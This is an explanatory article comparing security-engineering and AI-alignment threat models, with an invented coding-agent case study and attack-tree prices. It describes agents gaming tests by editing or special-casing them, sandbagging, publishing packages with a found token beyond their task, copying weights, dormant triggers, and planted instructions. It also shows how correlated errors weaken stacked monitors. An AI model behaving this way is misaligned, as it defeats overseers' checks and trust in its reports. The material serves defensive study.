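# Threat models in computer security and in AI alignment research

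## Two meanings of "threat model"

A threat model is a statement of what someone wants to protect, from whom or what, through which paths, and under which assumptions. Computer security engineers have written threat models for software since at least 1999, mainly to find weaknesses in a design while it is still easy to change. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use the term for an account of how ordinary training of an AI system could end in a catastrophe. Both groups now study the same systems, but an alignment threat model may not include the attacker that a security engineer would expect.

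### The security engineer's version

Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, defines a threat model in the usual security sense, as a description of the attackers who might try to subvert a system, their capabilities and their objective. The terms that go with this definition are easiest to learn from an example. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, mentions a sign-up process that collects pictures of customers' identity documents, which the company never uses again. Suppose an online shop does this.

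The pictures are an asset, meaning something whose loss, disclosure or alteration would matter. An attacker has a goal, some access and some resources, and a useful threat model includes all three. A thief who wants identities to sell has the same access as any customer and perhaps a few weeks to work. A resentful employee has much better access. A foreign intelligence service has more access and more resources than either, so a shop that plans only for the thief will buy different defences from one that plans for the intelligence service.

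The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something in or get something out: the upload form, the staff's administration page, the backups, and the support inbox where customers send pictures when the form breaks. A trust boundary runs between the customer's browser and the shop's server. The server has to check whatever crosses it, because a file named as a photograph may be a program. Controls make an attack less likely or less damaging. The shop might encrypt the pictures, delete them after thirty days, and let only two people open them (a rule called least privilege). A fraudster could still talk one of those two people into opening the wrong file. This is residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place and that someone with the authority to do so has decided to accept.

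*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) reduces the scheme to an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can exploit. The defender tries to preserve the asset's confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability (it is there when someone needs it).

To build such a model, many practitioners work through four questions, which Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014:

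- What are we working on? The team settles which system, or which part of one, it is looking at.
- What can go wrong? Here it collects the threats.
- What are we going to do about it? Each threat gets a response, even if the response is to live with it.
- Did we do a good job? At the end the team looks back over its own work.

The questions are worded carefully. Teams often answer "What are we working on?" with a diagram of how data flows through the system. Shostack objects to the variant "What are we building?" because it brings in all the existing parts that nobody wants to revisit. "What can go wrong?" deliberately omits the word "threat" so that both an executive and a programmer can answer it. Engineers who want more structure use a checklist such as STRIDE, which names six kinds of attack. The answer to "What are we going to do about it?" can be to mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept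 it or transfer it to someone else. The online shop can easily eliminate its risk by no longer collecting the pictures.

The question "Did we do a good job?" started as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find any threats) and grew to cover whether anyone fixed the problems. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a short statement of common principles, fifteen practitioners including Shostack worded it as "a good enough job". Shostack thinks the softer wording helps beginners but notes that "good enough" is hard to define.

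None of the four questions mentions an attacker. Shostack says they work for crossing a busy street, and the Threat Modeling Manifesto warns against focusing too much on adversaries. Aalto University's *Threats and Risks*, a course page for software students, includes unintentional threats as well as intentional ones. So the questions are broad enough to cover an AI system that goes wrong by itself. The tools engineers use to answer them are narrower. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that the inventors of STRIDE, one such tool, assumed software would do the same thing every time, and that because the models behind today's chatbots don't, a defender can offer only statistical assurance about them.

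### The alignment researcher's version

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave probably the plainest statement of the other meaning in his slides *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. He said that a threat model combines a development model, which describes how people arrive at a powerful AI system, with a risk model, which describes how that system leads to an existential catastrophe. His example of a development model is gradient descent on training data, the standard procedure that adjusts a system's parameters in small steps so that its outputs score better. He added that both halves must be about the same kind of system. If the development model describes today's training methods but the risk model describes a catastrophe caused by a quite different kind of system, we learn little about either. Shah also conceded that the field did not yet have compelling examples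 of the two halves.

The usage had settled by November 2022, when *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collected the team's posts on the subject, including a review of the literature on threat models. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) gives a more general definition, which characterises a class of threat models by the source of the bad outcomes, described so that people can pick interventions against it. Alignment researchers start with a training run and ask what it might produce, whereas security engineers start with an attacker who has a goal.

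The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three conditions for the story to reach its end. The system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The description of the third condition could appear in a security document, since it covers how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels the AI can reach and which actions it has permission to take.

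Four terms recur in these stories, and people outside the field often run them together.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals, or shows behaviour, that its developers or deployers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It is safest to read "goal" here as shorthand for what the system's behaviour tends to bring about, without assuming that the system has a mind. The report likewise defines the relevant capabilities by a system's outputs and their effects, with no assumption about consciousness.

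Reward hacking means scoring well on the measure of a task without doing what the measure was meant to capture. The textbook example is a cleaning robot that switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess. Reward hacking and closely related failures have many other names, including specification gaming, reward gaming and "goodharting". *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists more and notes that the underlying failure is similar even where the technical details differ. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), loophole-finding by AI systems is now a leading concern among people who design tests. This is a problem because the field relies on tests for much of its evidence.

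A model is scheming when it hides its aims from its overseers in order to pursue them later. Jha and colleagues set out the argument for expecting this, which is that a system with a long-term objective its developers would reject has an incentive to conceal that objective until nobody can interfere. For example, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. Scheming would look like this from outside, but the result does not establish that the models had a lasting hidden aim, because the researchers had given them the reason to underperform.

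Loss of control is the final outcome, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For example, a model might copy its weights, the file of learned numbers that defines it, to servers its developer cannot reach and keep running there. In at least one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented to it as its own weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, described the gap between such demonstrations and a system that could actually persist as still large. Definitions differ on whether the loss can be temporary, which affects whether a given incident counts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) includes temporary losses.

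A typical alignment threat model describes a sequence of events: training rewards the model for exploiting a loophole, the model develops a goal nobody chose, it conceals that goal while it is weak, and eventually its developers can no longer stop it. Experts dispute every step. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

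Under such a model, making the product work better can make the threat worse, which is odd from an engineer's point of view. Jha and colleagues give the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce with confidence. Someone worried about misinformation will want fewer of them, but someone worried about an AI takeover may object to the same improvement unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Reducing hallucinations makes the system more competent, and the takeover scenario depends on a competent system.

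### Misuse is a separate threat

All of this is distinct from a person using an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, sorts risks by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI's help to attack a power grid. In misalignment, it is the AI, which causes harm that it "knows" the developer did not intend. The paper uses "knows" very loosely, so that even an instinctive bias left over from training counts. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

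Solving misalignment would not solve misuse, and could make it worse. A system that faithfully does what its user wants will do so for a malicious user too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, proposes dropping the distinction between the two. He argues that AI systems are becoming agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Misusing an agent then consists of telling it to do something bad, and after that instruction the episode looks the same as one in which the agent started on its own. Ngo would speak instead of "misaligned coalitions" of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, and would mostly not ask who is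 in charge of them. He is probably right about detection, since much the same monitoring serves both purposes. Prevention is harder to merge, because a company can close a malicious user's account but can't use that remedy when the problem came from training.

### Safety, security and the model that fits neither

Engineers in many industries distinguish safety, which deals with unintended harm, from security, which deals with deliberate harm. Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to what he receives, and if his number differs from hers, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum does not protect against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match.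 To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code computed with a secret key that only they have.

Let L(d, x) be the loss when a system of design d meets an input x. A safety engineer chooses d to minimize the average of L(d, x) over likely inputs, while a security engineer chooses d to minimize its maximum over all inputs an attacker could supply. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) notes that a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time once an attacker controls what triggers it.

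A second way to draw the line is by the direction of the harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, and security as preventing the surroundings from harming the system. She concludes that security threat modelling is not suited to measuring the harms an AI model may cause, and that the risk assessments used in safety engineering are better suited. Khlaaf also objects to calling alignment "safety". For example, it is a requirement that a self-driving car take the correct lane for its turn, because that is what its makers want. It is a safety property that the car not force another driver to brake hard while doing so, and a car can fully satisfy its makers' wishes and still lack that property.

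The two criteria usually agree. A thief copying a database is a security matter under both, and a brake wearing out is a safety matter under both. They disagree when a user gets a chatbot to help with a weapon, because there is an adversary but the harm falls on people outside the system. Rescorla calls the distinction conventional but not universal, and says the lines are blurry. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both safety and security. Qi and colleagues say this could cause misunderstanding in international talks on AI, as it did in talks on nuclear weapons.

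Lin and colleagues put misaligned objectives under safety, and Qi and colleagues do the same with uncontrolled "rogue" AI, because no malicious person is involved and the harm falls on the outside world. But a checksum works against noise because noise doesn't adapt to it, and a model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it is adapting to the check, as Eve does. This is why Jha and colleagues describe the relation between people and such a system, in the takeover story, as adversarial, and why Shah and colleagues name the AI itself as the adversary. The direction of harm also becomes a less reliable guide, since a model that disables its own monitoring damages the integrity of the system it is part of.

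The security template does not fit well either. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes every threat in a standard form that includes the attacker's position and knowledge. For a model that has gone wrong in training, it lists the position as "None (emergent from training)" and the knowledge as "N/A". Some writers supply an attacker by treating the model as an insider, like an employee who abuses authorised access. Others leave open who is behind the attack. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), the vast majority of work on AI systems that attack at somebody's direction would also help if a model began attacking with nobody directing it.

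The term "misaligned model" covers quite different things, which is part of the difficulty. The agent that walked to the wrong spot failed by accident, and moving the coin a few times in testing exposes the problem. A scheming model would be an opponent, and tests that it can recognise would reveal little about it. When a model has passed its tests, the developer may not know which description applies.

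The two traditions also weigh evidence differently. In security research, one working attack is enough to discredit a defence. Alignment researchers face what Shah and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. They have to prepare for severe harm before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause it, because waiting to observe the harm is unacceptable. This affects how much loss anyone can tolerate. The owner of the online shop can comfortably accept a residual risk. Safety engineers likewise set a tolerable risk for each hazard, but Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet do this well for AI, whose failures are too novel and irregular to quantify as engineers do for older control systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists designing usable red lines for loss of control as research to be done.

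The two kinds of threat model also differ in who should act on them. Shostack wants each team to handle the threats to the part it is working on. An alignment threat model is meant primarily for whoever trains the AI, though some of its remedies are up to governments. The two kinds compare as follows on five points.

| | Security threat model | Alignment threat model |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A person or group with a goal, access and resources | The AI system itself |
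| Where the threat comes from | Someone outside, or an insider, who exploits a weakness in the system | The training process and the behaviour it produced |
| What evidence counts | Working attacks, known vulnerabilities, past incidents | Arguments about training, laboratory experiments, and tests that the model may recognise as tests |
| What loss is tolerable | The residual risk that the system's owner has accepted | No agreed level for severe harm, and no option of waiting to see it happen |
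| Who must act on the result | The team that builds or runs the system | The developer that trains the model, those who deploy it, and governments |

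## One coding agent modelled by both methods

The two kinds of threat model are easier to compare when both describe the same system. The system in this section is invented, along with its prices and probabilities.

A company of forty people sells invoicing software to small businesses. It runs a coding agent on its own servers, using a language model that an outside developer trained. The agent reads issue reports in which customers describe faults and ask for features. It then edits the company's code, runs the tests and proposes a change, which a programmer approves or rejects. It handles about 200 issues a week, or roughly 10,000 a year.

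To run the tests, the agent has to fetch packages, the ready-made components that most software depends on. It downloads them from servers called package registries. Anyone can publish on the public registry, where the company offers its customers a small plug-in. The company keeps its internal packages on a private registry. One token, which is a password for programs, lets the test machine read from and publish to both registries.

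### The security engineer's model

*Threat Modeling*, by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, describes the method Microsoft developed. The method starts with a data-flow diagram, which has symbols for processes (programs that run), data stores (files and databases), interactors (people and outside systems), the data flows between them, and trust boundaries.

In the diagram of the coding agent, customers send reports to the issue tracker. The agent reads these reports and the code in the repository, where the company keeps every version of its code. It sends edited code to the test runner, a separate program in a sandbox (an environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it). The test runner fetches packages from the two registries, runs the tests and returns the results. The agent then writes its proposed change to the repository and a record of its steps to a log, and a programmer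 reads the change.

Nobody in that description reads the log. Hernan and colleagues treat a data store that nobody reads as a sign of a mistake in the diagram. Here the mistake may well be the company's, for leaving the log unread, so we will assume from now on that a programmer reads it every Friday.

The assets include the code, the token, the invoices that customers attach to their reports, and the customers' willingness to install updates. The tests are an asset too, because the company relies on them to decide whether a change works.

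Trust boundaries run between the customers and the issue tracker, between the company and the public registry, and around the sandbox. The agent sits on the company's side, next to the repository and the log. Hernan and colleagues suggest spending more effort on data flows with more exposure. This is a compromise between a strict theorist, who would ignore a flow that stays inside a trust boundary because the team trusts both ends, and a practitioner, who would answer that anything can fail. The flow from the agent to its log stays inside the company's boundary, so it will get little attention.

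The engineer next applies STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat, each of which violates one property of a secure system. Processes are open to all six. Data stores and data flows are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and interactors are open to spoofing and repudiation. With two processes, four data stores and three interactors, the engineer has 30 combinations to check before getting to the data flows. The table gives one threat from each category, with short definitions that follow Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

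| Category | Meaning | Property it breaks | One threat to the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A false claim of identity | Authentication | An outsider gives a public package the name of an internal one, and the test runner downloads it |
| Tampering | Unauthorised changes to data | Integrity | A customer hides instructions in an issue report, and the agent follows them and weakens the code |
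| Repudiation | Doing something and denying it | Non-repudiation | The agent and the programmers share an account, so nobody can show who made a change |
| Information disclosure | Leaking sensitive data | Confidentiality | The agent pastes test output containing the token into a public reply |
| Denial of service | Crashing or overloading a system | Availability | Somebody files ten thousand reports and uses up the agent's computing budget |
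| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | Authorisation | Code in a test escapes from the sandbox and takes over the server that builds releases |

A list like this does not show how an attacker might combine several steps. For that, Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts the attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches. Some branches are alternatives, so the attacker needs only one of them (an OR node). Others are steps that the attacker must complete together (an AND node). If every leaf has a price, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child and an AND node costs the sum of its children. A small tree for the coding agent, in outline form:

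- Goal: get malicious code into a product the company ships. Cheapest route: $1,550.
  - Impersonate an internal package: $1,550 (AND)
    - Learn its name from an error message that a customer posted: $500
    - Publish a package with that name on the public registry: $50
    - Get the agent to ask for it without naming the private registry: $1,000
  - Publish a false plug-in with the company's token: $3,050 (AND)
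    - Get the token: $3,000 (OR)
      - Make the test runner print it: $3,000
      - Bribe a programmer: $30,000
    - Publish the plug-in: $50
  - Get a malicious change past review: $7,000 (AND)
    - Plant instructions that the agent follows: $2,000
    - Disguise the change so that the programmer misses it: $5,000

The easiest route is a known attack called dependency confusion. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) work through it in *Threat Modeling for AI* for a similar agent that writes Rust code. The attacker asks the agent to use an internal package, and the agent adds the name to the project's dependency list without specifying its registry. The build tool looks first in the public registry, where the attacker has published a package under that name.

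The tree also makes it easy to try out defences. If the company forces every internal name to resolve to the private registry, the impersonation branch closes and the cheapest route costs $3,050. If it also replaces the token with one that cannot publish, the cheapest route costs $7,000. Schneier warns, in effect, that a defence raises an attacker's costs only as far as the price of the next cheapest attack. In his example, paying the person who knows a safe's combination more raises the price of bribing him from $20,000 to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably because an attacker would then hire thugs instead.

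Finally, the engineer ranks the threats, usually by multiplying each threat's chance of occurring in a year by the loss it would cause.

| Threat | Chance in a year | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token in a public reply | 3% | $1,000,000 | $30,000 |
| Impersonated package | 5% | $400,000 | $20,000 |
| Planted instructions | 1% | $1,500,000 | $15,000 |
| Escape from the sandbox | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | $10,000 |
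| Flood of reports | 60% | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Shared account | 10% | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The company would start with the token. It might still fix the shared account on the same day, because giving the agent its own account takes an hour and the ranking doesn't consider how much effort each fix takes.

### The alignment researcher's model

An alignment researcher would start earlier, with the training run, which the diagram doesn't show. Suppose the developer first trained the model to predict text and then trained it on coding exercises, reinforcing whatever scored well. The score went up when the tests passed, when the model finished within a step limit, and when human raters liked the result. Rewarding any of these could produce behaviour that neither the developer nor the company wants.

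A model under pressure to pass tests can raise its score by fixing the code, but also by weakening the test or by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. The last two are reward hacking, and the model needs only write access to the tests and enough skill to work out what they check. The company would have a good chance of noticing before any customer got a wrong invoice. Edits to test files show up in the repository, and if the company keeps some tests where the agent cannot read them, cheating leads to higher scores on the visible tests than on the hidden ones.

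*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation, in which a capable agent pursues a goal that was right in training but goes wrong in a new environment. In the exercises, deleting and rebuilding a database did no harm because every exercise began with a fresh copy. At the company, a wrong setting could make the same command delete real invoices. The model would only have to fail to distinguish the two situations. A careful reader of the log might notice the habit in earlier deletions that happened to do no damage.

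The limit on steps rewards the agent for getting round obstacles. Suppose a bug in an internal package blocks its work. The agent finds the token in the test machine's settings, repairs the package and publishes the new version for the whole company, which nobody asked it to do. To do this, it would need to know that the token exists and what it gives access to, and be able to run commands. The survey calls this pattern semantic privilege escalation, in which the system permits every step but the steps together go beyond what anyone meant to authorise. A control that checks one command at a time would let them all through. The person who reads the log on Fridays might notice earlier, failed attempts if they know what to look for.

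Approval by raters is the training pressure that worries alignment researchers most, because it rewards whatever looks right to the rater. The result could be as mild as a summary that leaves out a failing test, or as severe as a scheming model that hides a flaw in the product to use later. A scheming model would need an aim that persists across tasks, although each run starts without a memory of the others. It would have to tell a test from real work and know which flaws this company's programmers tend to overlook. It would also need a plan in which a flaw in invoicing software is useful, and sceptics have good reason to doubt that it would have one. The same model would have a much shorter path to something that matters if it were editing its own developer's training code.

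There might be little warning before the harm. The survey goes further and claims that no evaluation before deployment can detect this kind of failure, because the agent by definition behaves correctly under evaluation. That follows from the definition, but a real model might be bad at concealment, and weaker versions would presumably make clumsy attempts first. The model's written reasoning may not give reliable warning, however. The survey cites an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which biased prompts led models to give plausible explanations that did not reflect how they had reached their answers.

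Both models of the coding agent include the planted issue report. In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft attributes such attacks partly to training, since developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, and a compliant model is easier for an outsider to steer. The alignment researcher can therefore explain why the agent is vulnerable to the attack that the security engineer identifies.

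A blog post from 2022 made an early attempt to join the methods more fully. Its starting point was that anyone who wants to test a dangerous AI safely needs a container it cannot break out of, and that building one is a computer security problem. Security engineers decide first how strong an opponent to plan for. Alignment work, the post complained, was often vague on this point, or assumed an opponent that knows practically everything. It proposed four levels:

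- a system made by scaling up the machine learning of the day, which learns mostly by trial and error
- a system that can also turn algorithms from research papers into working code and run them
- a superintelligence that still obeys the known limits of computation
- a purely theoretical system with unlimited computing power

A researcher could then ask which controls would hold at each level. This is sensible, because planning only for the top level could mean discarding methods that work against the systems people will actually face. But the levels fit current systems less well. The ability to write and run code was supposed to distinguish the second level, but coding agents now do this routinely, including agents whose other abilities fit the first. The levels also cover only what a system can do. They are defined on the assumption that the system is an opponent, and leave out the training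 pressures that would make it one.

### Where the arithmetic strains

Suppose the company adds the scheming agent to its ranking. It estimates the loss at $50 million, since every customer would have the flawed product, and the chance at 1 in 100,000 a year. The expected loss is $500 a year, which ranks the threat last, below the shared account. If the chance is really 1 in 100, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and the threat ranks first by a wide margin. The company can estimate the chance of an impersonated package from how often this has happened to others. Nobody has a comparable record for scheming agents, so their place in the ranking depends on a guess.

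Security engineers already avoid relying on a flaw being rare when an attacker can trigger it on purpose. With AI agents, rare failures are a problem even without an attacker, because the agents repeat actions many times and their failures can coincide.

Consider three controls on the coding agent: a filter that looks for planted instructions in issue reports, a reviewer that reads each proposed change, and a monitor that reads the log. Each of them misses 10% of harmful attempts. The chance that all three miss the same attempt is

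P(filter misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the filter missed) × P(monitor misses, given that both missed).

If the failures are independent, every factor is 0.1 and the product is 0.001, so 1 attempt in 1,000 (0.1%) gets through. If the attempts that get past the filter also get past the reviewer and the monitor, the last two factors are 1 and 100 in 1,000 (10%) get through. If each later control misses half of what got past the earlier ones, 25 in 1,000 (2.5%) get through. Tested alone, each control misses 10% in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, the company has to run the same attempts through all three controls and count how many get past every one. An attacker who can keep trying will search for attempts that get past all three.

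Even the 10% holds only for attempts that are visible to a control. The survey argues that a control that reads only one layer of a system gives no protection against an attack that stays in another layer. The filter reads only issue reports, so it would miss every attack made by tampering with a public package that the company already uses. The survey presents its claim about layers as a formal result, though the claim follows almost immediately from how the survey defines them.

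Repetition works against the company as well. Suppose the agent does something seriously harmful in 1 run out of 100,000. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such failure over a year's 10,000 runs is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%. Microsoft gives an example at a larger scale, in which a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions might occur thousands of times a day in a global product.

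If the runs are not independent, the 9.5% is wrong, and possibly too high. In the extreme case, all 10,000 runs fail together or none do. The chance of any failure in the year is then 1 in 100,000, but it would come as 10,000 failures at once. The average number of failures is 0.1 either way. For a company that can undo one bad change in an afternoon but not ten thousand, failures that all happen together may well be worse. Multiplying likelihood by impact does not show this difference unless somebody lists the ten thousand failures as a separate threat with its own loss.

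A failure rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident of it from testing alone, the developer would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. Those runs would have to resemble the company's real work. The model would also have to behave the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, which an alignment researcher will not assume.

Copies of one model are likely to fail together, even without communicating, because they have the same weights and therefore the same flaws from training. Most systems add some randomness when a model picks its words, so two copies may phrase an answer differently, but they pick from the same probabilities. A planted text that steers one copy will probably steer the others. If a model has learned that weakening a test is an acceptable way to finish a task, a second copy that reviews the change may well accept it too. This matters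 for the three controls because the cheapest way for the company to build them is to give new instructions to the model it already runs.

The available measurements compare different models, which should be harder to fool in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. A pair built on the same underlying model reached 97%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

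Kim and colleagues also had some models grade others. The graders scored models weaker than themselves too highly, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. A company that uses one model to review another's code should expect the reviewer to approve mistakes in a similar way.

Voting does not solve this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 it gives as typical among human forecasters.

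These results come from exams and forecasts. None of the tests involved planted instructions or sabotage, and none compared copies of one model. Extending the results to copies is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since copies share everything that different models share, plus their weights. The survey recommends mixing models from different families so that an attack on one agent spreads less easily to the rest. On this evidence, that would help less than one might expect. Controls of a different kind, such as a fixed rule about registries, a token that cannot publish, or a programmer who isn't in a hurry, would bring the company closer to having independent checks.

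### How current guidance adapts the method

Security practitioners disagree about how much of their method has to change. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, argues that the basic questions work for any software and that engineers do not need a longer checklist. Her firm, Shostack + Associates, has found that clients who work through the existing catalogues of AI threats keep finding things they already knew or cannot act on. The firm offers a deliberately short supplement to STRIDE called PHANTOM-B. The post also advertises the firm's book, but its complaint about catalogues fits common experience with compliance exercises.

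Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel start from the assets. In the usual approach, a team starts from a known attack and asks whether somebody could carry it out against the product, so it has to repeat the analysis for each new attack. The Intel researchers sort assets into eight types: inputs, outputs, details about outputs (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validation and monitoring, the results of validation and monitoring, and hyperparameters (the settings that govern a model's design and training). For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it, using nine graded capabilities in place of the traditional confidentiality, integrity and availability. Four are degrees of reading, four are degrees of writing, and the ninth is withholding the asset.

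The most useful of the nine for an agent is "contribute", which means adding something to an asset without being able to read it. A customer who writes an issue report has full control over that report. The customer can only contribute to the whole set of material the agent reads during the task, which includes code the customer never sees, but that is enough access to plant instructions.

The team then compares its record with a library of attacks, each described by the capabilities it requires. For example, one way to build a hidden trigger into an image classifier requires the attacker to contribute to the training data and later make small changes to the classifier's input images. If the team finds that an attacker could do both, the attack is in scope. When a new attack appears, the team adds one entry to the library without having to analyse the product again. For components made elsewhere,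 such as the invoicing company's model, the team records its assumptions and the reasons for them, such as the maker's reputation.

This is tidier than STRIDE and better suited to AI, but it still requires an attacker at every step. The Rust example covers an outsider manipulating the model, but not the model leaving out the registry's name through a habit of its own. The scheme could easily include that case by asking, for each asset, which of the nine capabilities the agent itself has. The coding agent can inspect every issue report and change the tests, which are the company's criteria for validation. A team that wrote this down might notice that it lets the agent edit the tests used to judge the agent's work.

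Microsoft's guidance covers motivated attackers, as is usual, but also accidents, such as users trusting wrong output. For systems at very large scale, it ranks threats by impact alone instead of multiplying likelihood by impact, on the grounds that a small likelihood creates false comfort about a severe risk. Likelihood is used to choose the kind of response, so frequent failures get automatic controls, while rare, severe ones may rely on human review. The guidance also recommends that teams list the actions the system must never take.

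Ranking by impact alone moves the scheming agent from the bottom of the company's list to the top, whatever its probability. This avoids the worst mistake in the table. But anyone can imagine a threat with an enormous loss, and without likelihoods the company cannot choose between two such threats or decide when it has done enough. Most people who apply this rule will probably still consider likelihood without saying so, by leaving out scenarios they find far-fetched.

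*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* makes the biggest concession to the alignment side. It places 116 papers on a grid of seven layers, from the underlying model up to governance, and four time spans between when an attack is planted and when it takes effect. One entry is alignment failure, a threat with "no external adversary". The survey divides this into drift, where behaviour moves away from the intended course over many sessions, and dormant behaviour, which stays hidden until a trigger sets it off. Long-term monitoring can catch drift, but dormant behaviour leaves nothing unusual to log before the trigger, so a developer would have to find it inside the model itself.

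The evidence for dormant behaviour is weaker than its place in the grid suggests. The survey relies on work by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained hidden triggers into models and found that standard safety training did not remove them. This shows that the behaviour can survive safety training, but leaves open whether ordinary training would ever produce it. Elsewhere the survey classifies the same work under supply-chain attacks, in which an outsider tampers with training. Only 9 of the survey's 144 placements concern slow threats in the top three layers, but one person did all the sorting, so this count of neglected areas also needs some caution.

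### What each method misses

An alignment researcher could finish the whole exercise without finding the $1,550 route, because it works even on an agent that does exactly what its developer intended. The agent asks for a package by name and gets somebody else's. The researcher could also miss the shared account, the flood of reports and a thief who copies the token from a programmer's laptop, since none of these depends on how the model turned out.

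The security engineer has no row for cheating on tests, because no outsider takes part and the agent has permission to edit the tests. She could file it under tampering, but only after deciding that the agent's permitted edits are suspect. Her threat model also omits drift and the possibility that the agent might behave better under review than at other times. It doesn't change when the developer releases a new version of the language model, whereas an alignment researcher would want to start again from the new training run.

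Both methods identify the token as a risk. The security engineer worries that somebody will steal it, and the alignment researcher worries that the agent will use it. Using a token without permission to publish addresses both concerns and costs very little.

Much of what the engineer misses comes from where she draws the trust boundary in her diagram. In their example, Hernan and colleagues draw the salespeople's computers as outside systems, because an attacker who controls one need not use the company's software or follow its rules. The invoicing company could likewise treat its agent as an outside system, separated from the rest by a trust boundary. STRIDE would then flag the agent's edits to the tests as possible tampering, though the engineer would still need the alignment researcher to tell her which kinds of tampering this model's training makes likely. The arrow from the agent to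 its log would also cross the new boundary, so the company would use a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, to write the log.

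## The argument over the security mindset

The security mindset is the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail instead of how it ought to work. People who have it find it easy to look at their own software as an outsider would. Some alignment researchers think their field needs the same habit, while others think it assumes an opponent that the alignment problem doesn't have. They have argued about this in a handful of essays and some long comment threads, and part of the dispute comes from people using the term to mean different things.

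### Ants, passwords and assumptions

*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) opens with an ant farm that came without ants. The buyer filled in a card with an address, and the company posted a tube of live ants to it. Schneier's friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send them to any address he wrote on the card. He also mentions a student who collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name. Someone with the security mindset wonders who else could collect the car, while most customers would be glad it was so easy.

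Schneier contrasts this habit with engineering, which he describes as thinking about how to make things work. Several of his readers objected that good engineers think about failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, preferred the usual distinction between accidents and deliberate attacks. He added that the engineer's advice is often more useful, because accidents can be far more common than attacks.

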